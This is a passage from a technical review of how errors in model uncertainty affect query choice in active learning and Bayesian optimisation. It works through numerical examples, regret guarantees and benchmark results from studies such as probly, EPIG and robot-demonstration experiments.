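Bergna and colleagues tested active learning on five regression data sets, starting with 1,024 labels and adding another 1,024 by choosing the points with the highest variance. Separate outputs gave a lower final error in seven of ten comparisons, but every difference was smaller than the variation between runs. For example, TabICL's error on a robot-arm data set was 0.0796 with separate outputs and 0.0805 without, with standard deviations of about 0.001. The large starting set may have left few large gaps to find.

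The recorded targets identify the epistemic part of the variance only for the artificial tasks. On real data the network has to infer the noise from patterns seen in training, so noise that depends on several variables at once, or that isn't Gaussian, could be counted as epistemic. The new outputs also describe each input separately and don't give a joint distribution over functions, so for Thompson sampling Bergna and colleagues draw a value for each candidate independently. Among 1,000 candidates with the same mean and variance, the most extreme independent draw lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, even if the candidates are so close together that their true values must be almost equal. The strength of exploration therefore depends partly on how many candidates the user lists in each region.

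## How wrong uncertainty misleads the choice of queries

Suppose an algorithm is searching for a function's maximum and must choose between two inputs, A and B. The best value observed so far is 1.0. At A, which is close to earlier observations, the model predicts 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At B, which is in an unexplored region, it predicts 0.6, and a well-calibrated standard deviation would be 0.5. The table shows how B's scores change if the model gives a standard deviation of only 0.1 instead.

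| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.020 |
| B, honest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.060 |
| B, overconfident | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0000007 |

Both rules query B when its standard deviation is accurate, but switch to A when it is overconfident. Expected improvement is especially sensitive to this error. Making the standard deviation five times too small cuts B's score by a factor of more than 80,000, because a result would have to be four standard deviations above the mean, rather than 0.8, to beat 1.0.

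The error can persist, because querying A provides no information about B if the model treats the two values as unrelated. Suppose measurements of A have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and keep averaging 1.0. A's upper confidence bound falls towards 1.0 but stays above B's bound of 0.8, so with a fixed weight on uncertainty the algorithm never queries B. A's expected improvement falls towards zero, but it drops below B's only after nearly 800 million more measurements.

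Overestimated uncertainty usually corrects itself. If the model's uncertainty at B is too high, the algorithm queries B, and the new observation reduces the excess. This wastes some queries, but it is less serious than underestimated uncertainty, which can keep the algorithm from querying a region for the whole search.

### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

A scale error multiplies every variance by the same factor. It does not change which point has the largest variance, but it can change which has the highest upper confidence bound. If the model's standard deviations for A and B were both a fifth of the correct values, A would score 1.02 and B 0.8. Raising the weight β from 2 to 10 would cancel this error.

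In the table, only B's standard deviation is wrong, so multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor cannot correct them. But B still has the larger standard deviation, so the maximum-variance rule would choose it, as would the upper confidence bound with any β above 8.

Now suppose the model's standard deviation at B is 0.02, perhaps because of feature collapse. B then has both the lower mean and the lower standard deviation, so the upper confidence bound is higher at A for any positive β. Expected improvement is also higher at A, even if both standard deviations are multiplied by the same factor, and maximum variance selects A too. Rescaling all the standard deviations by one factor to fit held-out data corrects their scale but leaves their ranking unchanged, so a wrong ranking requires a different model or a query rule that does not depend on the variance.

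### When the variance is too large

Inflated variance tends to send queries to the edges of the domain, because an input at the edge has observations on only one side. Suppose the kernel is exp(−r), with r measured in lengthscales, and observations are noiseless. The variance is 0.46 at an input halfway between two observations one lengthscale apart, and 0.63 at an edge input half a lengthscale from its only neighbour. With β = 2, the upper confidence bound is higher at the edge, so the edge is queried, unless the mean at the interior input is at least 0.23 higher. If the model inflates all standard deviations fivefold, the interior mean must be 1.15 higher, which is more than one prior standard deviation.

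In one dimension this uses at most two queries before the edges have data. A cube with 20 dimensions has more than a million corners, and if the lengthscale is short, an observation at one corner gives little information about the others. An algorithm that favours uncertainty too strongly can use all its queries there. Expected improvement is less prone to this because it searches close to the best point when observations are practically uncorrelated, as Hvarfner and colleagues proved.

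Collecting more data does not correct an algorithm that mistakes measurement noise for uncertainty about the mean. Suppose a third candidate, C, has a mean of 0.5 and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. After 100 measurements, the uncertainty about C's mean is only about 0.04, so its upper confidence bound should be 0.58. If the algorithm uses the total spread of outcomes instead, C's bound is 1.3, which is higher than A's. More measurements don't reduce the noise, so C's bound stays at 1.3 and the algorithm can keep choosing C indefinitely.

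### Thompson sampling from a wrong posterior

Thompson sampling has no β to adjust, so an error in the posterior's spread directly changes how often the algorithm explores. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) illustrates this with a two-option bandit problem. Option 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and option 2 has a mean reward of 0.5, each with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The prior wrongly ranks option 2 higher, with means of 0.1 for option 1 and 0.9 for option 2, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

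They ran the algorithm for 100 rounds, 1,000 times over, with the exact posterior and with two altered ones. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by 0.3 made the algorithm settle mostly on the worse option, and multiplying them by 4.5 made it try the worse option too often. Both versions lost more reward than exact sampling. The narrowed posterior lost reward because it gave the algorithm too few chances to try option 1. Once the algorithm has learned that option 2 pays about 0.5, a draw from the exact posterior favours an untried option 1 in 21% of rounds, compared with about 0.4% for the narrowed posterior.

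The usual measure of such losses is regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward received, summed over all rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round tends to zero. Phan and colleagues prove that even a small, constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to T. In one construction, an algorithm using the approximate posterior never selects the better option. Rewards from the worse option give no information about the difference between the two, so the exact posterior never becomes certain enough to reveal the mistake.

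The errors an approximate posterior q can make depend on how its difference from the exact posterior p is measured. Mean-field inference minimises KL(q ‖ p). Even when this divergence is small, q can leave out the better option if p gives that option little probability. A small KL(p ‖ q) prevents this, but q can still keep putting some extra probability on the worse option.

For the first kind of error, occasional random choices are enough to make regret grow more slowly than T again. The probability of a random choice can shrink to zero over time, as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite. A probability of 1/t in round t meets this condition and produces only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. Random choices can't correct the second kind of error, because the algorithm already explores too much.

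Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, study bandits whose rewards are successes or failures. Their algorithm chooses the option with the highest upper quantile of the approximate posterior, and they show that bounding both divergences is enough for its regret to grow roughly as √T. Checking this condition for a neural network would require the exact posterior, which the approximation was meant to avoid computing.

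### What the regret guarantee needs from the variance

For Gaussian processes, the best-known guarantee concerns the upper confidence bound. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, first assume that the function is a draw from a GP with a known kernel and noise level. For a finite set of N candidates, they let the weight on the standard deviation grow slowly:

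β_t = √(2 log(N t² π² / (6δ)))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value then lies within β_t standard deviations of the mean at every candidate in every round. The rest of the proof depends on this. The upper bound at the best candidate is at least the true maximum, and the algorithm queries the input x_t with the highest upper bound, so the upper bound at x_t is also at least the true maximum. The true value at x_t is at least the lower bound there. The loss in round t is therefore at most the gap between the two bounds at x_t, which is 2β_t s(x_t).

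The last step limits how often the algorithm can query inputs with a high variance. Each such query yields information about the function, and the total available from T observations is at most γ_T, the maximum information gain. This gives

regret ≤ √(C T β_T² γ_T), with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σ²)

For a Gaussian kernel in d dimensions, γ_T grows only as (log T)^(d+1), so the average loss tends to zero.

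If the variance at the maximum is too small, the first step fails. Suppose B's true value is 1.4. The correct interval, 0.6 ± 1.0, contains it, but the too-narrow one, 0.6 ± 0.2, does not. The algorithm keeps querying A and loses 0.4 each time, although the formula 2βs limits the loss to 0.2 at the start and to less after every measurement. A model with too little variance therefore gives a smaller regret bound that no longer holds.

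The growing β_t provides some protection. With two candidates and δ = 0.1, it reaches 4.5 in round 25, and the algorithm then queries B for the first time, although the model's uncertainty there is still 0.1. If that uncertainty were 0.01, β_t would have to exceed 40, which would take about 10¹⁷³ rounds. Researchers often weaken this protection by reducing β_t. In tests with 1,000 candidates, Srinivas and colleagues found that the algorithm did better when they divided β_t² by five, which lowers the final β_t from 6.9 to 3.1.

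They also prove a version for a fixed function that need not be a draw from the GP. The function must belong to the space that the kernel defines, and its norm, a measure of complexity in that space, must be below a known limit. The regret bound is then γ_T√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(γ_T T) for a function drawn from the GP, as *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) summarises. A linear model with M features has a γ_T of order M log T, so a finite set of features can give a very low regret bound. But the bound applies only if the true function is a linear combination of those features, and a model with variance starvation gives the same uncertainty estimates when it is not.

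Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, allow the function to differ from one that meets the assumptions by up to ε at any input. This biases the GP's mean, but its variance does not reflect the bias because it does not depend on the observed values. If ε is known, they add ε√t/σ to β_t. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this adds 3.2 after 1,000 queries. The additional regret is of order εT√γ_T, and no algorithm can avoid an additional loss of order εT in general.

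*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the remaining factor √γ_T for many kernels, up to logarithmic factors. It splits the domain and fits a separate model in each part, so that a misfit in one region does not distort predictions in others. These results help when the model is slightly wrong everywhere. If the model has missed a tall peak altogether, ε is as large as the error in the peak's height, and the guarantee is almost useless.

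### Regions that expected improvement never visits

Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, prove that, under mild conditions on the kernel and the function, expected improvement with a fixed GP eventually queries arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. The Gaussian kernel does not meet those conditions. Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, gives a case where the search gets stuck with this kernel, even though the GP is computed exactly and its settings are not fitted to the data.

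In an example from Yarotsky, the task is to minimise −exp(−x²) between −1 and 1, using the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²). The search starts at 0, where the minimum is. Its next queries are −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1, 0.0036 and −0.0000073, and after that they move ever closer to 0. Another infinitely differentiable function could have the same values at all these points and a lower minimum between them. The algorithm would make the same queries and never find that minimum, because this kernel lets the variance vanish even where there are no observations. Yarotsky needed arithmetic with 300 decimal digits to follow the sequence, so on an ordinary computer rounding errors would interfere first. He recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn, and notes that occasionally querying points from a fixed sequence that fills the domain would also restore convergence.

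Estimating the kernel settings during the search causes a more practical problem, which also affects Matérn kernels. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) studies an algorithm that estimates the prior variance by maximum likelihood after each noiseless observation. For a given lengthscale, the estimate is R²/n, where R measures how complex a function must be to fit the n observations. If the true function belongs to the kernel's space, R never exceeds a fixed limit, so the estimate must eventually shrink as n grows.

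This reduces the reported uncertainty everywhere. If R stays the same while n rises from 4 to 100, the standard deviation at a remote input can fall from 0.5 to 0.1 with no observations nearby, which is the same error as in the two-candidate example. Bull proves that for some smooth functions, expected improvement with this estimate almost certainly never gets close to the minimum. Using R² instead of R²/n restores convergence. Choosing a fixed share of the queries at random also restores it, at nearly the best possible worst-case rate.

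### Lengthscales estimated from the wrong region

A Bayesian optimisation algorithm's own queries can lead it to infer the wrong lengthscale. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) illustrates this with a function that is almost linear except for one narrow peak. A GP with a stationary kernel assumes that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, so observations from the smooth part make a long lengthscale look almost certain, and the resulting confidence interval excludes the peak. Averaging over many plausible lengthscales does not help, because nearly all of them are too long.

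*Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) uses a similar function to show the effect on queries. After five observations, the algorithm keeps querying x = 1 if it uses the maximum-likelihood lengthscale, whereas a suitable shorter lengthscale leaves enough uncertainty for it to find the maximum at x = 0.3.

Berkenkamp and colleagues solve this by gradually shortening the lengthscale during the search, regardless of the data. Eventually it is short enough for the true function, and the regret guarantee applies again. But the lengthscale keeps shrinking, so exploration takes more evaluations. For a Gaussian kernel, the bound on γ_T is proportional to 1/ℓ^d, so halving the lengthscale in five dimensions multiplies the bound by 32.

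The algorithm of Ziomek and colleagues adds shorter lengthscales over time but keeps the longer ones available. Each round, it uses the lengthscale with the lowest theoretical regret so far and drops any whose results are worse than its own bound allows. If continual shortening makes the regret bound g times larger than with the best lengthscale, this method makes it only about log g times larger, or 4.6 times for g = 100. The user still has to choose how fast to introduce shorter lengthscales, and the search can still miss a peak narrower than the current lengthscales.

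### Random queries as a safeguard

If the variance is correct, querying the point where it is largest is an efficient way to learn a function. Srinivas and colleagues show that points chosen this way provide at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same size would provide. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2024), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, prove that random queries reduce the largest remaining variance at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

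After n random queries with noisy observations, the largest variance anywhere in the domain is, with high probability, at most of order σ²γ_n/n. Without noise, for a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, this maximum falls roughly as n^(−2ν/d). With ν = 5/2 and two dimensions, doubling the number of queries divides it by about 5.7. The proof requires that the kernel's eigenvalues decay polynomially, that n exceeds a threshold, and that the sampling distribution gives every part of the domain some probability.

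Random selection is attractive when the uncertainty comes from a neural network, mainly because it does not use the reported variance, so an overconfident model cannot prevent it from sampling a region. The theorem applies to Gaussian processes with a known kernel, and it does not guarantee that a network's variance will be correct after the data are collected.

Methods with equal convergence rates can still differ greatly in practice, because the constant depends on the sampling distribution. If a region contains 0.1% of a pool, 100 random queries miss it 90% of the time, whereas querying the point of maximum variance could reach it immediately if the model's uncertainty is accurate. This is consistent with the naval propulsion data, on which an exact GP learned much more from high-variance queries than from random ones.

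Salgia and colleagues also build an optimiser on random exploration. It samples the current search region at random, discards every input whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower bound, and repeats. Overconfidence does not affect the random sampling, but it can make the algorithm discard the true maximum and never sample there again. This happens if the confidence interval at the maximum is too narrow and too low.

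### Why queried data are not a random sample

An algorithm that chooses its own queries collects more data where earlier results were promising or the model is uncertain. The inputs are then unrepresentative of the domain, and each one depends on the outcomes before it. A Bayesian model with the right prior and noise distribution needs no correction for this, because the query rule uses only data already collected, so the probability of choosing an input cancels out of Bayes' rule. But the model is usually wrong somewhere, and the algorithm may never query the inputs that would reveal the error.

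Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Unbiased Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Estimation*, propose a way to correct kernel settings. A bandit algorithm decides when to add a random query, based on how good the results of random and ordinary queries have been. To fit the settings, the method scatters new points at random over the domain, gives each the value of the nearest real observation, and maximises the likelihood of these artificial data. This stops regions with many observations from dominating the fit. They prove that the method converges in long searches if random data would identify the right settings. In a short search, the artificial points in an empty region only copy values from its surroundings, so they can't reveal a narrow peak inside it.

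Calibration checks on queried data likewise do not test the interval at B. Selection can also produce errors at the inputs the algorithm prefers. Suppose 1,000 candidates have the same true value, and a model's predictions for them have independent errors with a correctly stated standard deviation. About 95% of the model's 95% intervals contain the true value. But a greedy rule selects the input with the highest prediction, which is almost certainly more than two standard deviations too high, so the interval there will almost certainly miss the true value.

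Conformal prediction adjusts a model's intervals using held-out errors. The method divides the size of each held-out error by the model's standard deviation at that point and, with 99 such ratios, takes the 90th smallest as the multiplier for new intervals. An interval extending that many standard deviations either side of the prediction contains the next outcome with a probability of at least 90%, even if the model is wrong. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the held-out points and the new one would be equally likely in any order, and a query chosen for its high score does not meet this condition.

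Suppose the held-out inputs all resemble A, where the model is accurate, and the multiplier is 1.6. The interval at B is then 0.44 to 0.76, far below the true value of 1.4. The method also can't help if the model ranks inputs by uncertainty in the wrong order, because it multiplies every standard deviation by the same number.

The standard way to correct for unrepresentative data is to weight them. If an active learner draws inputs from a pool of N with known probabilities q(x), weighting each error by 1/(Nq(x)) gives an unbiased estimate of the average error over the pool. A similar weighting extends conformal prediction to cases where the distribution of inputs has changed. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth correct this kind of bias in active learning, but Ha and colleagues note that this correction applies only to finite pools, not to the continuous domains of Bayesian optimisation.

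Weighting fails if the algorithm always takes the highest score, because every other input has a probability of zero. Choosing a tenth of the queries uniformly at random solves this and keeps every weight at or below 10. The estimate is then right on average, but a single run can still miss a small region. If a region holds 1% of the pool and 10 of 100 queries are random, on average only 0.1 of those random queries fall in it. Reliable evidence about such a region requires deliberately collecting labels there, which is possible only if someone already suspects that the model is wrong there.

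## What experiments in active learning show

In most active-learning experiments, researchers judge a query rule by the accuracy of the model it produces. They hide the labels of a large data set, reveal a few at random, and then reveal more in rounds for the examples the rule selects. They usually report test accuracy averaged over all rounds, which favours rules that improve the model early. This tests the model's uncertainty only indirectly, because accuracy also depends on how well the model learns from the labels it gets.

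### A benchmark of uncertainty methods

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared about twenty uncertainty methods in this way on CIFAR-10 and two tabular data sets, letter and RandomRBF. The letter data set describes 20,000 capital letters by numerical features, and RandomRBF contains a million synthetic points in five classes. On CIFAR-10 and letter, each run began with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled examples and added 1,000 per round, reaching 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 11,000 on letter. On RandomRBF, each run began with 100 and added 100 per round, reaching 1,600.

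The table gives the average test accuracy over the rounds. For ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian methods, the epistemic score is BALD's mutual information and the total score is the entropy of the average prediction.

| Model and choice of labels | Letter | RandomRBF | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
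| Plain network with label smoothing, margin | 0.971 | 0.893 | 0.819 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Mean-field network, epistemic | 0.955 | 0.316 | 0.783 |
| Mean-field network, total | 0.956 | 0.435 | 0.784 |
| Variational last layer, epistemic | 0.934 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
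| Variational last layer, total | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.822 |

On RandomRBF, every uncertainty method did worse than the plain network trained on randomly chosen points. The ensemble averages ten networks like the plain one, so it should predict at least as well from the same labels. Its score of 0.783 therefore suggests that the points it queried were less useful than random ones. Only label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels, improved on ordinary margin sampling, and only by 0.003.

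Results were much better on the letter dataset, where most methods beat random choice. Dropout and a few kinds of ensemble also beat margin sampling, by at most 0.004. Four methods, including SNGP, scored below 0.3, but their networks had hardly learned to recognise the letters, so those scores are weak evidence of the quality of their queries.

The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from better predictions. When the points to label were chosen at random, it matched the plain network with margin sampling, at about 0.815. Choosing points by uncertainty added about 0.03 for the ensemble and 0.02 for the plain network. Two single-network methods, the variational last layer and a distance-based classifier called DUQ, both reached 0.824.

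The epistemic and total scores of a given method use the same kind of model, so any difference in accuracy comes from the queries. On RandomRBF, switching dropout from its epistemic score to its total score raised the average accuracy from 0.655 to 0.822. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for nearly every method, although the variational last layer was an exception on RandomRBF. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost equal.

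This conflicts with the usual argument that a learner should ignore aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help a classifier place the boundary. They also point out that a query rule can only be as good as the estimate it uses, so the epistemic estimates may be at fault rather than the argument. Querying by total uncertainty can still waste queries on noise, but these three data sets may not contain a very noisy region.

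The way the benchmark selects labels may also have hurt the epistemic scores. Each round took the highest-scoring inputs all at once, without considering how much they overlapped. Suppose a GP with a Gaussian kernel has no data near two inputs that are a tenth of a lengthscale apart, and the variance at both is 1. A maximum-variance rule would put both in the batch. But a noiseless label at one would reduce the variance at the other to 0.01, so the second label would add little information. On RandomRBF, each batch of 100 also came from the top 0.0125% of about 800,000 candidates. If the most uncertain points were outliers, a whole round could go to inputs unlike almost everything in the test set.

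### Large errors and useful labels

Paplhám and colleagues found, using images labelled by several people, that even a correct uncertainty estimate can lead to labels of little value. They treated the distribution of human answers as the true probabilities and calculated the reducible error at each image as the model's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction.

They ranked fourteen or fifteen methods, depending on the data set, once by accuracy in active learning and once by how well each method's epistemic score picked out the images with the most reducible error. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.18 for CIFAR-10, −0.08 for a data set of facial ages, and −0.06 for the median of a suite of specialised image sets, including plankton and microscopy. With this few methods, a correlation below about 0.5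 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Random variation between training runs does not explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10, because each ranking there changed little between runs, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.89.

They then replaced the estimated uncertainty with the true reducible error of the current model. On most of the specialised image sets, a run started with 500 labels and added 500 per round. When the networks trained on one label per image, querying by true error did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven sets. On one of them, Pig, average accuracy was 0.477, compared with 0.510 for random choice. When the networks trained on the full distribution of human answers, the results stayed within 3% of random choice. Standard scores computed from the same network, such as entropy or margin, beat the true error in 79 of 81 comparisons.

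On the facial ages, with 100 labels at the start and 100 more per round, choosing faces to label by their true error worked better. For a deep ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years with random labels, 6.12 when faces were chosen by true error, and 6.09 when they were chosen by the ensemble's own epistemic score. Only a small final part of each age model was trained, on top of a fixed network, so a label for one face may have corrected predictions for many similar faces. Paplhám and colleagues did not test this explanation.

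The results elsewhere are poor because a label's value depends on the retrained model's errors at every input. Let R(D) be the average test loss of a model trained on the data D. The best score for choosing a single label is the expected error reduction:

a(x) = R(D) − E[R(D ∪ {(x, y)})]

The average is over the possible labels y at x. Suppose a rare kind of image makes up 0.1% of the test data and has a reducible error of 0.5, which one label would remove. That label lowers the average test loss by 0.0005. A common kind makes up 20% of the test data and has a reducible error of 0.05. If one label halves that error, it lowers the average test loss by 0.005, ten times as much.

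Some of the measured reducible error may remain however many labels are added. It is measured against the best possible prediction, so it includes errors caused by the network's architecture or imperfect training. A learner that queries the images with the largest measured error can therefore use its labels on images that the network would still misclassify after training on them.

Computing the expected error reduction exactly is rarely practical. With 10,000 candidates and ten classes, it would require training 100,000 models to choose one candidate to label. Even then, that candidate is only the best choice if no more labels will follow, because two labels that each help little alone can be valuable together.

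In another comparison, Paplhám and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 31 different rules for choosing which images to label. Rules that led to higher accuracy, the usual measure of success, also tended to leave less reducible error, with a rank correlation of 0.76 under the log loss. But the correlation between accuracy and how well a standard epistemic score located the remaining errors was only 0.17. Success in active learning is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty scores can locate its errors.

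### Scoring information about the test inputs

BALD, which measures how much a label should reveal about the model's parameters, takes no account of which inputs the model will face. It can favour an input that reveals a great deal about parameters that matter only in irrelevant regions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead. It scores an input by how much its label y should reveal about the label y* at a random test input x*:

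a(x) = E[I(y; y* | x, x*, D)]

Here I is mutual information, and the average is over test inputs x*. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by MacKay in 1992. Like expected error reduction, EPIG accounts for a label's effect on other inputs, but it doesn't require retraining the model for each candidate.

For a GP with Gaussian noise, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two labels given the data so far. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that the entropy of a GP's prediction after a new observation does not depend on the observed value. The score can therefore be computed exactly, without averaging over possible labels.

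Suppose a Gaussian process has a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1, noise variance 0.01 and one observation at x = 0. The only test input is x = 1, and the candidates are x = 0.5 and x = 10.

| Candidate | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| x = 10 | 3.3 bits | practically 0 |

BALD selects x = 10, where the model's epistemic uncertainty is highest. A label there provides no information about the function at x = 1, so EPIG selects x = 0.5.

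Bickford Smith and colleagues found in experiments that EPIG led to better predictions than BALD across a range of data sets and models. EPIG needs a sample of unlabelled test inputs, which is often easy to obtain. Using this sample makes it well suited to pools whose inputs have a different distribution from those the model will face, and to pools that contain irrelevant outliers. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* also describes a version that considers a set of test inputs jointly. It starts from the BALD score and subtracts any information that would still be missing if the learner knew all the labels in that set.

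EPIG does not correct overconfidence, because it computes the correlation from the model's own variances and covariances. If the variances and covariances of the GP in the example were a thousandth of the correct values, the EPIG score at x = 0.5 would fall from 1.2 bits to less than 0.001. If a network's predicted uncertainty is almost zero in an important region, EPIG calculates that more labels would provide almost no information about that region. It can then select labels that improve predictions elsewhere, even if the test sample includes many inputs from that region.

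### How little these pools test unfamiliar inputs

One objection to the evidence so far is that the starting labels, the pool and the test set usually come from the same distribution, so a learner that starts with many random labels has already seen examples from almost every region that affects the test score. A random set of 1,000 labels is more likely than not to include a point from any region that contains at least 0.07% of the pool. Getting every prediction wrong in a smaller region would lower accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, so the benefit of finding that region is smaller than the variation between runs in most of these experiments.

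Results on unfamiliar images support the objection. Hofman and colleagues also tested how well the epistemic scores of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks separated familiar images from clearly unfamiliar ones. An ensemble of ten last layers on one shared network did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.498). In active learning, its epistemic score still gave an average accuracy of 0.808, compared with 0.794 for the plain network with labels chosen at random. The variational last layer detected unfamiliar images less well than the plain network (AUROC 0.861 against 0.912), yet it was one of the best single-network methods for choosing labels. Paplhám and colleagues found that the rankings of methods on unfamiliar-image detection and active learning correlated at about 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and at a median of −0.21 on the specialised image sets.

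The bad results still matter despite this objection. On the naval propulsion data, the pool and the test set also came from the same distribution, but the learner began with only five labels, and querying by a mean-field network's variance was far worse than random choice. The low scores on RandomRBF, where the learner began with 100 labels, are a similar warning. Experiments with ordinary pools can therefore reveal an uncertainty estimate that leads to bad queries, but they give little advantage to one that would find a region missing from the training data. Testing that ability requires initial training data that leaves out an important part of the input space.

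### Simulated physical systems

Active learning suits scientific simulations because each label can require a lot of computation. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) studies simulations whose outcomes can fall into several separate groups. In one, five linked particles each have two resting positions, near −1 and 1, and random forces can push a particle from one to the other. The model predicts the particles' positions at four later times from their starting positions, the strength of the random forces and the strength of the links.

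An ensemble's epistemic variance can miss an important kind of disagreement in such a system. Suppose one network predicts that a particle will be close to −1 or close to 1 with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The two predictions have nearly the same variance, and because both have a mean of 0, the epistemic variance is zero. Yet one observation near 0 would practically rule out the first network. Mutual information detects the disagreement because it compares the whole distributions.

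For continuous outcomes of this kind, the mutual information has no exact formula. Guilhoto and colleagues therefore computed a lower bound on it for an ensemble of eight networks, each predicting a mixture of Gaussians. They started with 100 random labels and added 50 per round from a pool of 50,000 inputs. They tested two other methods for comparison: Core-Set, which spreads queries evenly over the network's features, and BAIT, which uses the gradients of the last layer. The table shows the final log loss on the particle system after 1,100 labels (lower is better).

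| Choice of labels | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Lower bound on mutual information | 71 |
| Epistemic variance | 122 |
| BAIT | 281 |
| Core-Set | 304 |
| Random | 518 |

Here both epistemic scores clearly beat random choice, unlike on RandomRBF. On the other two test systems, Core-Set did as well as the new score, with losses of 30.6 against 31.1 on the first and 1.99 for both on the second. In those systems, the inputs largely determine where the outcomes split into groups, so covering the inputs evenly is enough. This requires no estimate of predictive variance, but it does depend on the network's features.

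The losses on the particle system are large. For comparison, a fixed bell curve for each of the 20 predicted positions, ignoring the inputs, would have a loss of about 28 if each position has a spread of about 1. Even the best of these models was probably very overconfident on some test inputs. The better query rules reduced this problem considerably but did not remove it.

Researchers sometimes also use the model's uncertainty to decide when to stop collecting data. In *A fast Bayesian surrogate for the photon flux in ultra-peripheral collisions*, Ragoni and Seger (2026) trained a network to replace a slow integral that physicists use to calculate the flux of photons around a fast heavy nucleus. Their algorithm used Monte Carlo dropout to find the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, calculated the integral there and retrained the network. It stopped when the largest relative uncertainty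 across the range of interest fell below 15%.

The final network used about 2,000 integrals. In a check at one fixed distance from the nucleus, its predictions differed from the exact values by less than 2% on average. Ragoni and Seger say that the method needed about a hundredth as many integrals as uniform sampling, but they show no results for uniform sampling, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

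A stopping rule based on reported uncertainty can miss errors in regions without data. If the network is overconfident in such a region, the region passes the 15% test at once, and the algorithm stops without checking it. Ragoni and Seger tracked the loss on held-out points, which levelled off after round 70, but their stopping rule did not use it. A safer rule is easy to build with a simulator, because the user can calculate labels at a few random inputs from anywhere in the range and measure the actual error. The same check would often cost much more in a laboratory.

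### Robot demonstrations

Robot training offers a clearer test of uncertainty away from the training data, because a robot can face tasks that are missing from its training set. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) used a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it on 1,437 demonstrations of household tasks, then let it request demonstrations for ten target tasks. Seven of those tasks were absent from the training data, and the model initially failed at them almost every time. It succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at the other three.

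Four of the query rules used uncertainty. Two measured the disagreement between two separately trained models, using scores called VFD and GU. The other two placed a GP with a Gaussian kernel on the internal features of a single model and used the GP's predictive variance, which requires no labels. One used the features that combine images and instructions, and the other used features close to the action output. The researchers ran each rule for 15 rounds of five requests and repeated the experiment three times.

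| Choice of demonstrations | Final success rate | New demonstrations from 75 requests | Extra computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.7% | 46 | none |
| Disagreement, VFD | 61.9% | 69 | 44 minutes |
| Disagreement, GU | 64.4% | 63 | 45 minutes |
| GP on image and instruction features | 65.7% | 75 | 1 minute |
| GP on action features | 61.8% | 75 | 12 minutes |

All four uncertainty scores beat random choice, but three runs are too few to rank them against each other. Keller and colleagues also cite earlier work by Römer and colleagues, in which the VFD score needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the other rules tested.

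Part of the advantage over random choice arose because the procedure allowed requests for demonstrations that the model already had, and random choice wasted about 29 of its 75 requests on these. The GP scores wasted none, because the variance drops sharply at any input in the training set. A random rule restricted to new demonstrations would have been a fairer comparison. However, the number of new demonstrations does not explain everything, since GU obtained fewer of them than the GP on action features and still finished slightly ahead.

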